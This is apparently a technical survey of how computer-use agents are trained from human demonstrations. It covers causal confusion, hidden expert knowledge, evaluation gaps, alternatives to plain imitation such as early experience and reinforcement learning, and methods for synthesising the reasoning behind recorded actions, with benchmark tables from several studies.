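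To test the explanation, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of programs on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Both programs in a pair had the same demonstrations and network design, but one could also see the previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Programs that didn't see the number approached the expert's performance as the amount of data grew, while those that did needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the program that saw the previous action predicted held-out recordings better than the other program but played the game worse.

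The same pattern appears in other researchers' published results on driving in a realistic video game. Those results compared a program that saw the car's past positions with one that didn't.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

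The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but all three measures of driving favoured the program that was worse at prediction.

A computer-use agent could pick up similar cues. Many buttons change colour when the pointer is over them. If a recorder takes its screenshot just before each click, the right button is already highlighted because the person's pointer is over it. A model trained on these images could learn to click whatever is highlighted. In live use, nothing would be highlighted, because the agent chooses a position and clicks there without hovering first. The developer could remove the cue by taking the screenshot before the pointer moves, but would have to notice the cue first.

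Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate problem or another form of covariate shift. The paired experiments suggest that it is at least partly separate, because both programs in each pair faced the results of their own actions, but only the one with the extra cue did badly. DAgger can help because the agent's own attempts include cases where the cue doesn't match the right action, such as when a pedestrian is ahead but the brake light is off. But it can be slow. In the experiments with the added cue, it needed hundreds of expert answers on one control task and tens of thousands on the other.

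de Haan and colleagues proposed a quicker method. They trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, ran it with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks this took tens of attempts and found the right inputs. On the Atari games it improved all three programs, but it first required another network to split each image into separate factors. That would be much harder with a full computer screen. The method also needs a live environment, because the recordings alone can't show which inputs the expert was responding to.

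These fixes may not carry over from one setting to another. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further cases from robotics, including robots that link their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. It reports that each case has so far needed its own fix or costly expert queries, and that nobody has shown a fix for one case working on another.

### What the person knew and the recording left out

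Sometimes the recording does not contain the correct cue. Suppose a company accepts booking confirmations from only some hotels, and staff learn which ones by asking a colleague. Two employees looking at identical screens may then correctly click different files.

If 60% of the recordings show a click on the invoice and 40% show a click on the confirmation, the training loss is lowest when the model gives those clicks probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that chooses according to those probabilities is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for one that always picks the invoice. More recordings of the same kind would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

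An employee who already knows the rule doesn't look it up or ask about it on screen, so the recordings also don't show the agent how to find it out. An agent that copies the employee learns to choose without checking, and may then treat its guess as knowledge. In the recordings, an early click on the confirmation is good evidence that the employee knew the hotel was on the list, and the later steps follow from that. When the agent clicks the confirmation by chance, its history looks the same, so it continues as if it knew the hotel was on the list.

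DAgger doesn't solve this if the expert answers from the same private knowledge, because the answers will still conflict. The Mario experiment had such an expert, a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner saw only features of the image. With DAgger, Mario travelled at most about 3,030 units through stages that averaged roughly 4,250 units in length. Hidden information may explain some of that shortfall, but the learner was also a very simple model.

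Developers can create the same problem when they shorten the agent's input. If they drop old screenshots to save space, the person who made the recording may have acted on a screen that the model never sees. In the 2024 workshop paper *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues had to cut long web pages to fit their model's input limit. They had the full pages to compare with, so they were able to discard any example that had lost key information, such as the identifier of the field to fill in.

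### Better predictions, worse agents

The easiest way to test a copying agent is to measure its step accuracy on held-out recordings, as Li, Bishop and colleagues did. This test only puts the agent in situations that a person reached, so it can't show what happens after the agent's own mistakes. An agent can also score well by relying on a misleading cue, as in Pong. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe low loss on recordings combined with poor performance in use as typical of agents that have learned the wrong cause.

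Next-action accuracy also counts every step equally. In a 20-step expense claim, an agent that always chooses the wrong receipt but matches the person at every other step would score 95% and fail every time. An agent that completes the claim every time would score only 80% if it used keyboard shortcuts at four steps where the person did not.

Caccia and colleagues found a gap between how well web agents predicted other models' attempts at tasks and how often they succeeded themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on successful attempts by two larger models. The full dataset held 32,000 attempts and 140 million tokens. The main test was WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform, such as filling in forms and ordering equipment. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and tracked the agent's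 success rate and the probability it assigned to the larger models' attempts.

On new instances of familiar tasks, the agent that was worst at predicting those trajectories had the highest success rate. On tasks absent from training, agents trained at different learning rates all ended with similar predictions, but one lost most of its ability to do the tasks. It performed best after 5,120 training examples, but after 10,240 it completed only one task, probably by luck. On a task that asked it to switch to another user, it began every attempt by clicking an element called "a324", an identifier from an example in its instructions that showed how to format an answer. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning before acting.

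Caccia and colleagues suggest two causes: training only on situations the larger models had reached, and the loss of reasoning skills that the small model had before fine-tuning. The memorised identifier and the missing reasoning fit the second explanation better, but no experiment separated the two. They ran each setting only twice, and the demonstrations came from models rather than people. Many demonstrations also included written reasoning, so this wasn't pure action copying. Still, how well these agents predicted held-out trajectories was a poor basis for choosing among them.

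A developer therefore needs to run the agent live, on tasks held out from training. A live run puts the agent in situations that result from its own actions, which exposes accumulated errors and reliance on cues like the brake light. The tasks need to be held out because an agent can pass a live test on its training tasks by repeating a memorised sequence. The developer should also test at several points during training, since the best version may come early, and keep a second set of tasks for the final score. These tests are slow, and small ones are imprecise. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 4-point lead for one agent could easily be chance.

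Live tests can still miss failures caused by information the agent doesn't have. WorkArena's form-filling tasks give the agent a list of the values to enter, so it never needs to know what a colleague said. To test whether an agent copes without such information, the developer has to include tasks with instructions as incomplete as those in a real office, and check whether the agent asks for the missing details.

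## Can action data generalise without recorded reasoning?

Agents that copy actions often fail on unfamiliar tasks. The recordings may lack essential information about the person's reasons, or they may hold enough information but copying a narrow set of them may be a poor way to extract it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by keeping the same recordings and changing the training. Agents trained this way since 2025 have usually done better on unfamiliar tasks than agents that only copied, which suggests that copying itself causes part of the problem. Many of these agents write reasoning, but nobody recorded a person's reasoning for them to copy.

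### Trying the actions the expert did not take

A demonstration doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agent tries some alternatives to the expert's action at each step of a demonstration and records what it observes after each. Unlike DAgger, this requires no further answers from the expert, and nobody has to score the results. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, trying eight alternatives at each of 21,031 recorded steps gave 189,279 examples of an action and its result, including the expert's own actions.

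Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of using these examples. One trains the model to predict consequences. Given the history *h* and an action *a′*, it learns to predict the next observation *o′*, with the loss

$$L = -\sum \log p(o' \mid h, a')$$

In the expense example, the agent might attach the booking confirmation and get an error message about missing proof of payment. It would then learn to predict that message. The same network later learns to copy human actions in the ordinary way, so what it has learned about the software can influence which actions it chooses.

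The other method is reflection. The model receives the expert's action, the alternatives and the results of each, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to reproduce the explanation followed by the expert's action. The model is still learning to copy reasoning, but the reasons come from the agent's own trials.

Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain copying in eight environments, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each method used the same number of training updates. Both methods beat copying in all 24 combinations of model and environment. Three of the environments also had tests on unfamiliar tasks. The table gives averages over the three models. The search scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others are success rates.

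| Test | Before fine-tuning | Copying | Predicting consequences | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar rooms | 16.1 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar rooms | 9.7 | 67.2 | 75.2 | 73.7 |
| Tool use, familiar | 6.2 | 21.3 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Tool use with missing tools, missing details or long inputs | 4.9 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Search questions, familiar | 17.9 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
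| Search questions, unfamiliar | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 48.6 |

How well plain copying generalised depended on what changed. In the household tasks, most of the gain carried over to new rooms. In tool use, a 15-point gain on familiar tasks shrank to less than 2 points when tools or details were missing or the input was long. The new methods improved on that, but the agents still failed about nine times in ten.

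On unfamiliar tasks, predicting consequences worked about as well as reflection, even though it adds no reasoning text. The household result is the clearest evidence because those demonstrations contained no reasoning, whereas in other environments Zhang and colleagues kept any reasoning that came with the demonstrations. The household result suggests that much of what copying lacked was experience of other actions. Written reflection had a clear advantage on some familiar tasks. On planning trips under a budget and other constraints, for example, it added 12.8 to 15.0 points, compared with 5.5 to 8.9 for predicting consequences.

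A further comparison on one model tested whether explanations help without trials of the alternative actions. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on its explanations lowered success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 47.3% with plain copying to 25.0%. With explanations based on observed results, success was 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think the unsupported explanations contained invented facts.

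The method needs an environment where the agent can safely try different actions and return to each recorded step. A developer could build a copy of the expense portal for this, but shouldn't let an agent experiment with real claims. The method also captures only the immediate result of each action. If the portal accepts the booking confirmation but an accountant rejects the claim a week later, the next screen doesn't show the mistake.

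### Learning to recognise the expert's action

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, object that an agent trained on reflections is still copying text. Their method rewards the agent for judging actions correctly and lets it work out its own reasons:

1. The developer takes a step from a demonstration and has the model propose an action. If the proposal matches the expert's action, the developer discards it.
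2. The model sees the task, the recent history and both actions in random order. The prompt asks it to think about which is better and then give its choice.
3. The model answers eight times. Each answer earns 1 for choosing the expert's action or 0.1 for another permitted action, and loses 0.5 if it ignores the required format.
4. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more probable, including the reasoning in them. The algorithm is GRPO, the method of comparing attempts within a group that Xu and colleagues build on.
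5. The model then learns to produce actions itself, either by copying the demonstrations or through reinforcement learning that rewards it for matching the expert's action.

The agent never carries out the alternatives, so this training can use recordings from software that is unsafe to experiment with. But it assumes the expert's action is better, so the agent gets a lower reward for choosing an alternative even when that would also work.

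Nobody supplies reasoning text at any stage. But the model, Qwen3-8B, could reason at length before this training, so the method develops an existing skill and may help a model less if it lacks that skill.

| Training | Household, familiar rooms | Household, unfamiliar rooms | Online shop | Science tasks (next-action accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 56.4% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 25.2% |
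| Judging actions only | 72.9% | 72.4% | 7.4% | 26.7% |
| Copying | 85.7% | 82.8% | 28.0% | 42.8% |
| Early experience (reflection) | 87.9% | 85.8% | 31.0% | 45.6% |
| Judging, then copying | 91.4% | 87.3% | 31.6% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 84.3% | 29.4% | 43.0% |
| Judging, then reinforcement learning | 92.9% | 88.1% | 33.8% | 50.3% |

Adding the judging stage before copying improved scores on average by 5.07 points over copying alone and by 2.42 points over early experience. Both averages exclude the unfamiliar rooms and include next-action accuracy on the science tasks, a measure that can rise while an agent gets worse at finishing tasks. The judging stage also gave agents extra training that the copying-only agents didn't get, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the number of updates equal.

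Agents faced new tasks only in the unfamiliar rooms, which had just 134 tasks. Agents trained by copying solved 111, by early experience 115, and by judging followed by copying 117. The last method's two-task lead over early experience could easily be chance. The ranking was the same for a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, which solved 112, 118 and 122 tasks.

Training the model to judge actions had a larger effect on its own, raising success in unfamiliar rooms from 50.0% to 72.4% before the model was trained to produce the expert's actions. Comparing actions evidently taught the model something it could use in new rooms, though the same training added only 4.4 points in the online shop.

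Liu and colleagues also took models trained only on household tasks and tested them on mathematics problems (MATH-500) and difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Training on household tasks | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 86.9% | 51.5% |
| Copying | 87.0% | 44.6% |
| Early experience (reflection) | 86.9% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 52.4% |
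| Judging actions only | 87.7% | 53.4% |

Training the model to copy actions lowered its score on the science questions by about 7 points, far more than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. On one physics problem, the model trained to copy actions wrote 37,924 characters, including complaints about its lack of progress, and guessed wrong. The model trained to judge actions solved it in 10,669 characters.

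The evidence that judging improved general reasoning is weaker. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was 1.9 points, equal to the standard deviation of the untrained model's score between runs. Liu and colleagues also ran these tests before the model learned to produce actions. Copying actions in that next stage may damage its reasoning, so the results don't show that the best household agents kept their general skills.

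### Does reinforcement learning generalise where copying memorises?

Reinforcement learning can reward ways of succeeding that no demonstration contains. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on examples, then trained it further with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

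One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was following directions through city streets. The model answered with compass directions in training, but had to use words such as "left" and "right" in the test. In separate runs with images, Chu and colleagues changed the cards' colour or the city.

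| What changed in the test | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Direction words (share of steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Further fine-tuning reduced every score, while reinforcement learning raised them all. Reinforcement learning still needed some fine-tuning first, because without it the base model gave rambling answers that Chu and colleagues could not score. It also failed to restore the performance of a model that had been fine-tuned too much. Part of its advantage came from letting the model check an answer and try again. The card game score under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

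Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* but dispute the explanation. They saved the model at many points during fine-tuning and tested each version. In the card game, the score under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while the score under the training rule kept rising. By the end of fine-tuning, at checkpoint 1,100, the model had lost much of its ability to handle the new rule. Reinforcement learning restored part of that ability but generally didn't raise the score above its early peak. It helped only when started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems and so produced a useful mixture of successes and failures.

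They found a similar pattern when they trained models on mathematics and tested them on science, general knowledge, instruction following and safety. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.3% at its early peak, 51.1% at the end of fine-tuning and 54.6% after reinforcement learning. But the final model scored more than 4 points above the early version on two of the six tests, both of broad academic knowledge. It regained almost none of its lost score on instruction following.

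The two sets of results are compatible because Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with prolonged fine-tuning, while Jin and colleagues compared it with the best fine-tuning checkpoint. Jin and colleagues chose that checkpoint by its score on the unfamiliar test, which somewhat favours fine-tuning. A developer who tests only on familiar tasks would see steady improvement and miss the point where performance on unfamiliar tasks peaks. Caccia and colleagues' web agent did best halfway through training, which suggests that early stopping matters for agents too.

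Neither experiment compares action traces with reasoning traces. In the card game, the models overfitted even though the example answers included intermediate working, so adding reasoning to the examples doesn't by itself prevent overfitting. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to the fine-tuning loss. Many card problems have several correct formulas, and fine-tuning penalises any that differ from the example, whereas rewarding the right result gives credit to all of them. The narrow data may also contribute. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the generalisation gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

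If Jin and colleagues are right about the loss, reinforcement learning should help less when it rewards only the recorded action. That fits Liu and colleagues' experiment, where agents trained with this kind of reward solved two more tasks in the unfamiliar rooms than agents trained by copying. Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded agents for completing the task, and average success in the online shop rose from 46.9% after copying to 82.3%. Agents that had first learned to predict consequences reached 91.7%. Zhang and colleagues used familiar tasks and different models, so the comparison with Liu and colleagues' experiment is only suggestive.

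### When every attempt ends the same way

Reinforcement learning can also fail for an agent that writes no reasoning. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Minesweeper and two other puzzle games without telling it the rules. The agent received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. During a game it reasoned about the likely result of each move, and every five games it updated a written rulebook and list of strategies.

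Wang and colleagues also tried a version that output only actions. They ran it from the same position in groups of 8 to 64 attempts, and within each group it either won every game or lost every game. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so it could not improve the model.

The action-only agent probably made nearly the same moves in every attempt, since such uniform results would be very unlikely if the attempts differed much. An agent with an even chance of winning each game independently would get eight identical results less than 1% of the time. Writing reasoning first can add variety, because different wording or a different line of thought may lead to a different move.

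Wang and colleagues take the failure as evidence that reasoning is critical for this kind of training. But varied attempts may be enough, and a developer could also produce them by making the agent choose its actions more randomly. Rewarding individual steps would be another way to create differences between attempts. Zhang and colleagues' household and shopping agents learned from demonstrations without reasoning and then improved a great deal under GRPO, so starting from action data doesn't rule out such improvement.

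The full agent developed useful reasoning without any recorded reasoning to copy. After training on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, it won 46.9% of Minesweeper games with no further changes to its weights. The original model won 25.8% when given the rules. Some of the gain may come from the agent's rulebook, which it updated as it played and which the original model didn't have.

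### Predicting what people will do next

Recordings of everyday computer use, like the ones Meta collected, have no labels for what the person was trying to do or whether they succeeded. A model can still learn from them by predicting what the person will do next, because the recording shows what they did. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested this on a month of phone use by 20 people, which produced 1.9 million screenshots covering about 1,800 hours. A model that reads images turned the screenshots into some 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

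Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. Each predictor received 16 recent actions and predicted the next eight. Another model scored how similar the prediction was to what the person did, from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning on the actions raised the average score only from 0.18 to 0.21, below the 0.26 that Gemini 3.0 Flash, a larger commercial model, achieved without training on the person's data. Shaikh and colleagues' own system, LongNAP, reached 0.38 using the same small model. It writes out its reasoning about what the person is doing, uses that reasoning to search its notes from earlier predictions, then revises the reasoning and makes a prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the prediction resembles what the person did next.

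The recordings therefore held useful patterns that plain fine-tuning missed. The experiment doesn't show which part of LongNAP accounts for the improvement, because LongNAP adds written reasoning and a memory and also uses a different training signal. A single model supplied both the training reward and the test score, which could have inflated the result. However, two of the researchers compared predictions without relying on those scores, and LongNAP's predictions won 79% of their comparisons, while the fine-tuned model's won 29.5%.

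Accuracy was still low in absolute terms. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions, and about 26% of its most confident ones, scored at least 0.5, the level at which the main activity matches but some details differ. When Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, LongNAP scored an average of about 0.26, compared with 0.17 for fine-tuning and 0.23 for Gemini given examples from the person's past.

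These scores measure how well a model predicts what a person will do, not how well it completes tasks for them. If someone keeps watching videos in the evening instead of filing an expense claim, a good model would predict that they'll do it again, but an agent asked to file the claim shouldn't copy that behaviour.

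## How is an agent trained on reasoning when people recorded only their actions?

To train an agent to copy reasoning as well as actions, a developer needs a reasoning trace for each step. The developer can ask people to speak or type their thoughts as they work, or have a stronger model do similar tasks and use its reasoning. A model can also add reasoning to existing human recordings, either by attempting each step until it chooses the same action as the person, or by seeing the action and writing a reason for it. These options differ in cost and in how closely the text matches what the person was thinking.

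### Asking people to think aloud

ByteDance first tried adding reasoning to finished recordings of people using computers. According to its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the pilot failed because it was nearly impossible to recover what the annotator had been thinking. The company then had annotators think aloud while working on their own computers. Software transcribed the speech and matched it to the clicks, and a language model rewrote the transcript as coherent text. Some annotators were experts demonstrating complex tasks. Others were novices who had to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error or by searching the web, so their recordings can show an agent how to find out what to do, which expert recordings often don't show.

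Transcribing speech is now easy at scale. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people talking while they tried to use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Software transcribed the recordings and mapped the solutions each person tried, and its maps agreed moderately well with those made by human coders. Getting people to talk usefully during ordinary work is harder. *PointAloud* (2026) reports that users of think-aloud software often don't know what it is capturing, get little encouragement to speak, and either miss its feedback or find that it interrupts them. People also have to think aloud while they act, so the method can't add reasoning to a log that already exists.

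ByteDance also used a method that requires less work from annotators. At each step, the current agent proposes several actions with its reasoning, and the annotator accepts one or, if none is good enough, writes a better thought and action. As with DAgger, the data covers situations that the agent itself reaches.

### Using a stronger model's attempts

An agent can instead be trained on a teacher model's attempts, which can include written reasoning. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) automatically built 1,535 command-line tasks from 25 professional fields and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each one twice. They kept 2,852 of these attempts, averaging 53 turns. Training Qwen3.5-27B to copy them raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 46.8% to 60.7%.

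This requires a working environment for every task and a teacher that can do the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only half of a sample of 100 tasks. The trajectories also need cleaning. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that even strong models repeated themselves, wrote malformed tool calls and called tools that didn't exist. Many commercial models hide their reasoning, so a developer who uses one as the teacher gets only its actions. This approach also doesn't use human recordings, so the agent can't learn anything the employees knew but the teacher didn't.

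### Working back from a recorded action

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) describes the simplest way to reconstruct the missing reasoning. For each step of a human recording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives the task, the screenshot, the recorded action, and the earlier actions with the reasons already written for them. It then writes the thought behind the current action.

*UI-TARS* (2025), which covers an earlier version of ByteDance's agent, describes a similar method. It warns that a model that already knows the action may write reasoning that matches the action but doesn't lead to it. In the expense example, "I need to attach a document, so I will click the invoice" matches the click but gives no reason to choose the invoice over the booking confirmation.

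*UI-TARS* therefore added a second method, in which an early version of the agent saw only the history and produced several pairs of thought and action. A thought was kept if its action matched the recorded one. The agent wrote this reasoning before choosing an action, but poor reasoning can still lead to the recorded action. For example, an agent that always attaches the cheaper document would also click the €389 invoice. The method also provides no reasoning for steps where the agent fails to produce the recorded action, which may be the steps where it has most to learn from the person.

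### The loss over reasoning and actions

Once every step has a reasoning trace, the developer extends the loss mask to include it. If $r_{t,j}$ is token number *j* of the reasoning at step *t*, and *N* now counts both reasoning and action tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_{j}\log \pi(r_{t,j} \mid h_t,\, r_{t,<j}) + \sum_{k}\log \pi(a_{t,k} \mid h_t,\, r_t,\, a_{t,<k})\Big]$$

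*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* and Ishmam and Marino's *TimeWarp* both use losses of this kind.

The second term trains the model to predict the action given the recorded reasoning. If that reasoning ends with "I will attach the invoice", the model only has to find the invoice on the screen. So it learns most of the decision from the first term, which trains it to predict the reasoning. The reasoning also has much more weight in the average loss. If the reasoning about proof of payment takes 30 tokens and the click takes three, the click makes up only 9% of the tokens.

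Hu and Clune (2023) described this idea early on in *Thought Cloning*. Their loss has the same two terms and gives the thought term double weight. They tested it in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where an agent follows instructions such as picking up a key or opening a door. A hand-written program solved a million of these tasks, and fixed rules translated its internal state into thoughts such as "open red door to explore". One part of the agent learned to write the thoughts, and another learned to act on them.

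This agent learned faster than one trained only on actions and reached a higher success rate. Its advantage was larger on missions longer or more complex than most in training. Another agent with nearly the same design and size, but no training on the thoughts, also did worse, so the extra size didn't explain the result. When Hu and Clune supplied the solver's thoughts during the test, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions, so most of its failures when it generated its own thoughts came from those thoughts.

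An earlier version did well in training but often failed in testing, where it switched back and forth between wrong plans. It had always trained with the solver's correct thoughts as input, so it had never practised recovering from a bad thought of its own. This is another case of covariate shift, but here the unfamiliar input is the agent's own text. Hu and Clune fixed the problem by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's during training.

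Hu and Clune hoped that developers would later train agents on online videos of people talking while they work, using Baker and colleagues' method to infer the actions. BabyAI was an unusually easy case because each thought described the program state that had produced the action, whereas a recording of a person clicking through a website contains no record of what produced each click.

### Reflective reasoning in OpenCUA

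In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the reasoning behind recorded human actions. Annotators installed software that recorded their screen, mouse and keyboard, then reviewed each recording and described its goal. The dataset holds 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. For each click, Wang and colleagues used a screenshot from before the pointer started moving, so that the pointer's position couldn't reveal where the person clicked.

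They also let annotators make mistakes, so that the agent could learn to notice and fix them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed the recordings in three roles:

- A reflector compares the screens before and after each action. If the action was wrong or unnecessary, it explains why, and training skips that step. Otherwise it describes what the action changed.
- A generator writes the reasoning for the step, using the goal, the screenshots, the earlier actions and reflections, and the recorded action. A red marker and an enlarged image show it where the person clicked.
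- A summarizer rewrites vague goals and scores each recording for quality.

Suppose an employee attaches the booking confirmation by mistake and then removes it. The agent isn't trained to attach the confirmation, but it can learn to write that the wrong file is attached and to click "remove".

Fine-tuning on about 27,000 recordings without reasoning gave a 4.4% success rate on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a dataset of the same size with the full method, which includes reasoning, reached 18.5%. The full method also included choices about how many screenshots to show and how much general training data to add, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

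Other experiments varied one part of the method at a time. The "short" reasoning below follows an earlier project and has no reflections.

| What varied | Version | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the training data | Short | 11.5% |
| | Reflective | 15.3% |
| Formats in the training data | Thought and action | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of all three formats | 18.5% |
| Format the agent writes in use | Action only | 16.9% |
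| | Thought and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |

Reflective reasoning added 3.8 points, which Wang and colleagues think came from better error correction. Mixing formats helped even more, although some of those examples contained only the command and a one-line statement of the action. So examples without a reasoning trace are not harmful in themselves, at least when the model also trains on examples that have one.

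After training on the mixture, the model still scored 16.9% when it wrote only the action. Writing a thought added 1.6 points, or about six tasks. Most of the improvement over 4.4% therefore didn't depend on writing a longer thought during the task.

### How CoT-Factory writes and checks reasons

Wang and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model to write the reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, trained a small model specifically to write it. To test the model, they took Zou and colleagues' command-line trajectories, hid DeepSeek's original reasoning, and had the model write a replacement. They then compared student models trained on each version.

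At step *t*, this synthesis model receives the history $h_t$ and the recorded action $a_t$, then writes the reasoning $r_t$. The history contains earlier actions and observations but no reasoning. The model doesn't see the action's result or anything later, so that the reasoning doesn't use facts the agent couldn't have known when it acted.

To learn this, the model needs examples of reasoning paired with actions. Zhu and colleagues collected them by running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash once at each of 70,724 steps from 1,341 trajectories. DeepSeek wrote its reasoning and chose its own action, which didn't have to match the recorded one. At one step, for example, the recorded agent wrote an audit of a software release, while DeepSeek chose to inspect the project's change history first. The synthesis model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, then learned to write DeepSeek's reasoning at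 each step, given DeepSeek's action and the trajectory's history up to that step.

Each history repeats all the earlier ones from the same trajectory. Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this repetition by processing each trajectory once and branching off at every step to train on the reasoning there. This cut the tokens per pass through the data from 4.58 billion to 398 million, and the full training time from 471 GPU hours to 86.

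The recorded action may be one short command after a history of 100,000 tokens, so the model can drift into justifying some other action. Zhu and colleagues counter this with guidance. They left the action out of some training examples, so the model can also write reasoning without knowing the action. For each possible next token, it computes a score without the action, $\ell_u$, and a score with it, $\ell_c$. The guided score is

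$$\ell = \ell_u + w(\ell_c - \ell_u)$$

and they set *w* to 2. If "invoice" and "confirmation" have equal scores without the click, and the click puts "invoice" ahead by 1, guidance doubles the lead to 2 and raises the probability of "invoice" over "confirmation" from 73% to 88%.

Text that leads to the right action can still contain false statements, so a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, checks it. The checker rejects text that is empty, cut off or repetitive, or that copies much of the action. It then checks whether the reasoning could plausibly lead to the action. Finally, it extracts every problem, plan and piece of supporting analysis in the text and tests each against the history. It checks for unsupported facts, wrong arithmetic, and plans that present an expected result as something already observed. For example, "The invoice is marked paid" passes only if the agent has seen that on the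 invoice, and "the portal accepted the invoice" fails because the upload hasn't happened yet.

The system makes up to eight attempts to write the reasoning for each step and keeps the first that passes every test. If none passes, the action stays in the training data, but the student doesn't train on the unverified reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues applied the same quality criteria to other methods. Trace Inversion also trains a model to write reasoning for a known output. Reinforcement Learning Teachers (RLT) does the same, but also rewards the model when its text makes the output easier for the student to predict.

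| Method | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | GPU hours for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling until the action matches | 40.74% | 73.73% | 1,243 |
| RLT | 35.52% | 65.97% | 1,391 |
| Trace Inversion | 58.79% | 82.53% | 891 |
| CoT-Factory without guidance | 69.54% | 88.18% | 697 |
| CoT-Factory with guidance | 89.36% | 99.84% | 623 |

Resampling left more than a quarter of the steps without reasoning and took twice as long as CoT-Factory. Guidance needs more computation per token, but it saved time overall because fewer attempts failed. It helped most with long histories. Without guidance, 85.4% of first attempts were accepted for histories under 16,000 tokens, compared with 63.3% for histories between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Guidance raised the rate for the longer histories by 23.9 percentage points.

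### What the students learned

Zhu and colleagues then trained student models on the completed trajectories. The main student was another copy of Qwen3.5-4B. They tested it on two versions of Terminal-Bench, GAIA (questions for a general assistant), VitaBench (service tasks), AutomationBench (business software) and DeepPlanning (planning under constraints). The table also includes Variational Reasoning (VR), a method that generates several explanations and keeps the one that makes the recorded action most probable. All scores are percentages.

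| Training of the 4B student | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | GAIA | VitaBench | Automation-Bench | Deep-Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.35 | 28.75 | 44.85 | 10.00 | 19.71 | 21.25 |
| Actions, with reasoning removed | 3.33 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Actions, with original reasoning in view | 19.48 | 10.00 | 43.64 | 10.25 | 21.15 | 24.59 |
| Original reasoning and actions | 28.46 | 36.67 | 47.88 | 18.50 | 27.61 | 28.96 |
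| CoT-Factory reasoning and actions | 26.96 | 34.58 | 43.03 | 19.00 | 27.23 | 23.96 |
| Trace Inversion | 13.48 | 27.08 | 35.15 | 8.75 | 17.10 | 5.41 |
| VR | 13.10 | 25.83 | 33.93 | 9.50 | 18.86 | 5.83 |
| RLT | 10.48 | 22.92 | 30.30 | 4.50 | 8.61 | 13.33 |

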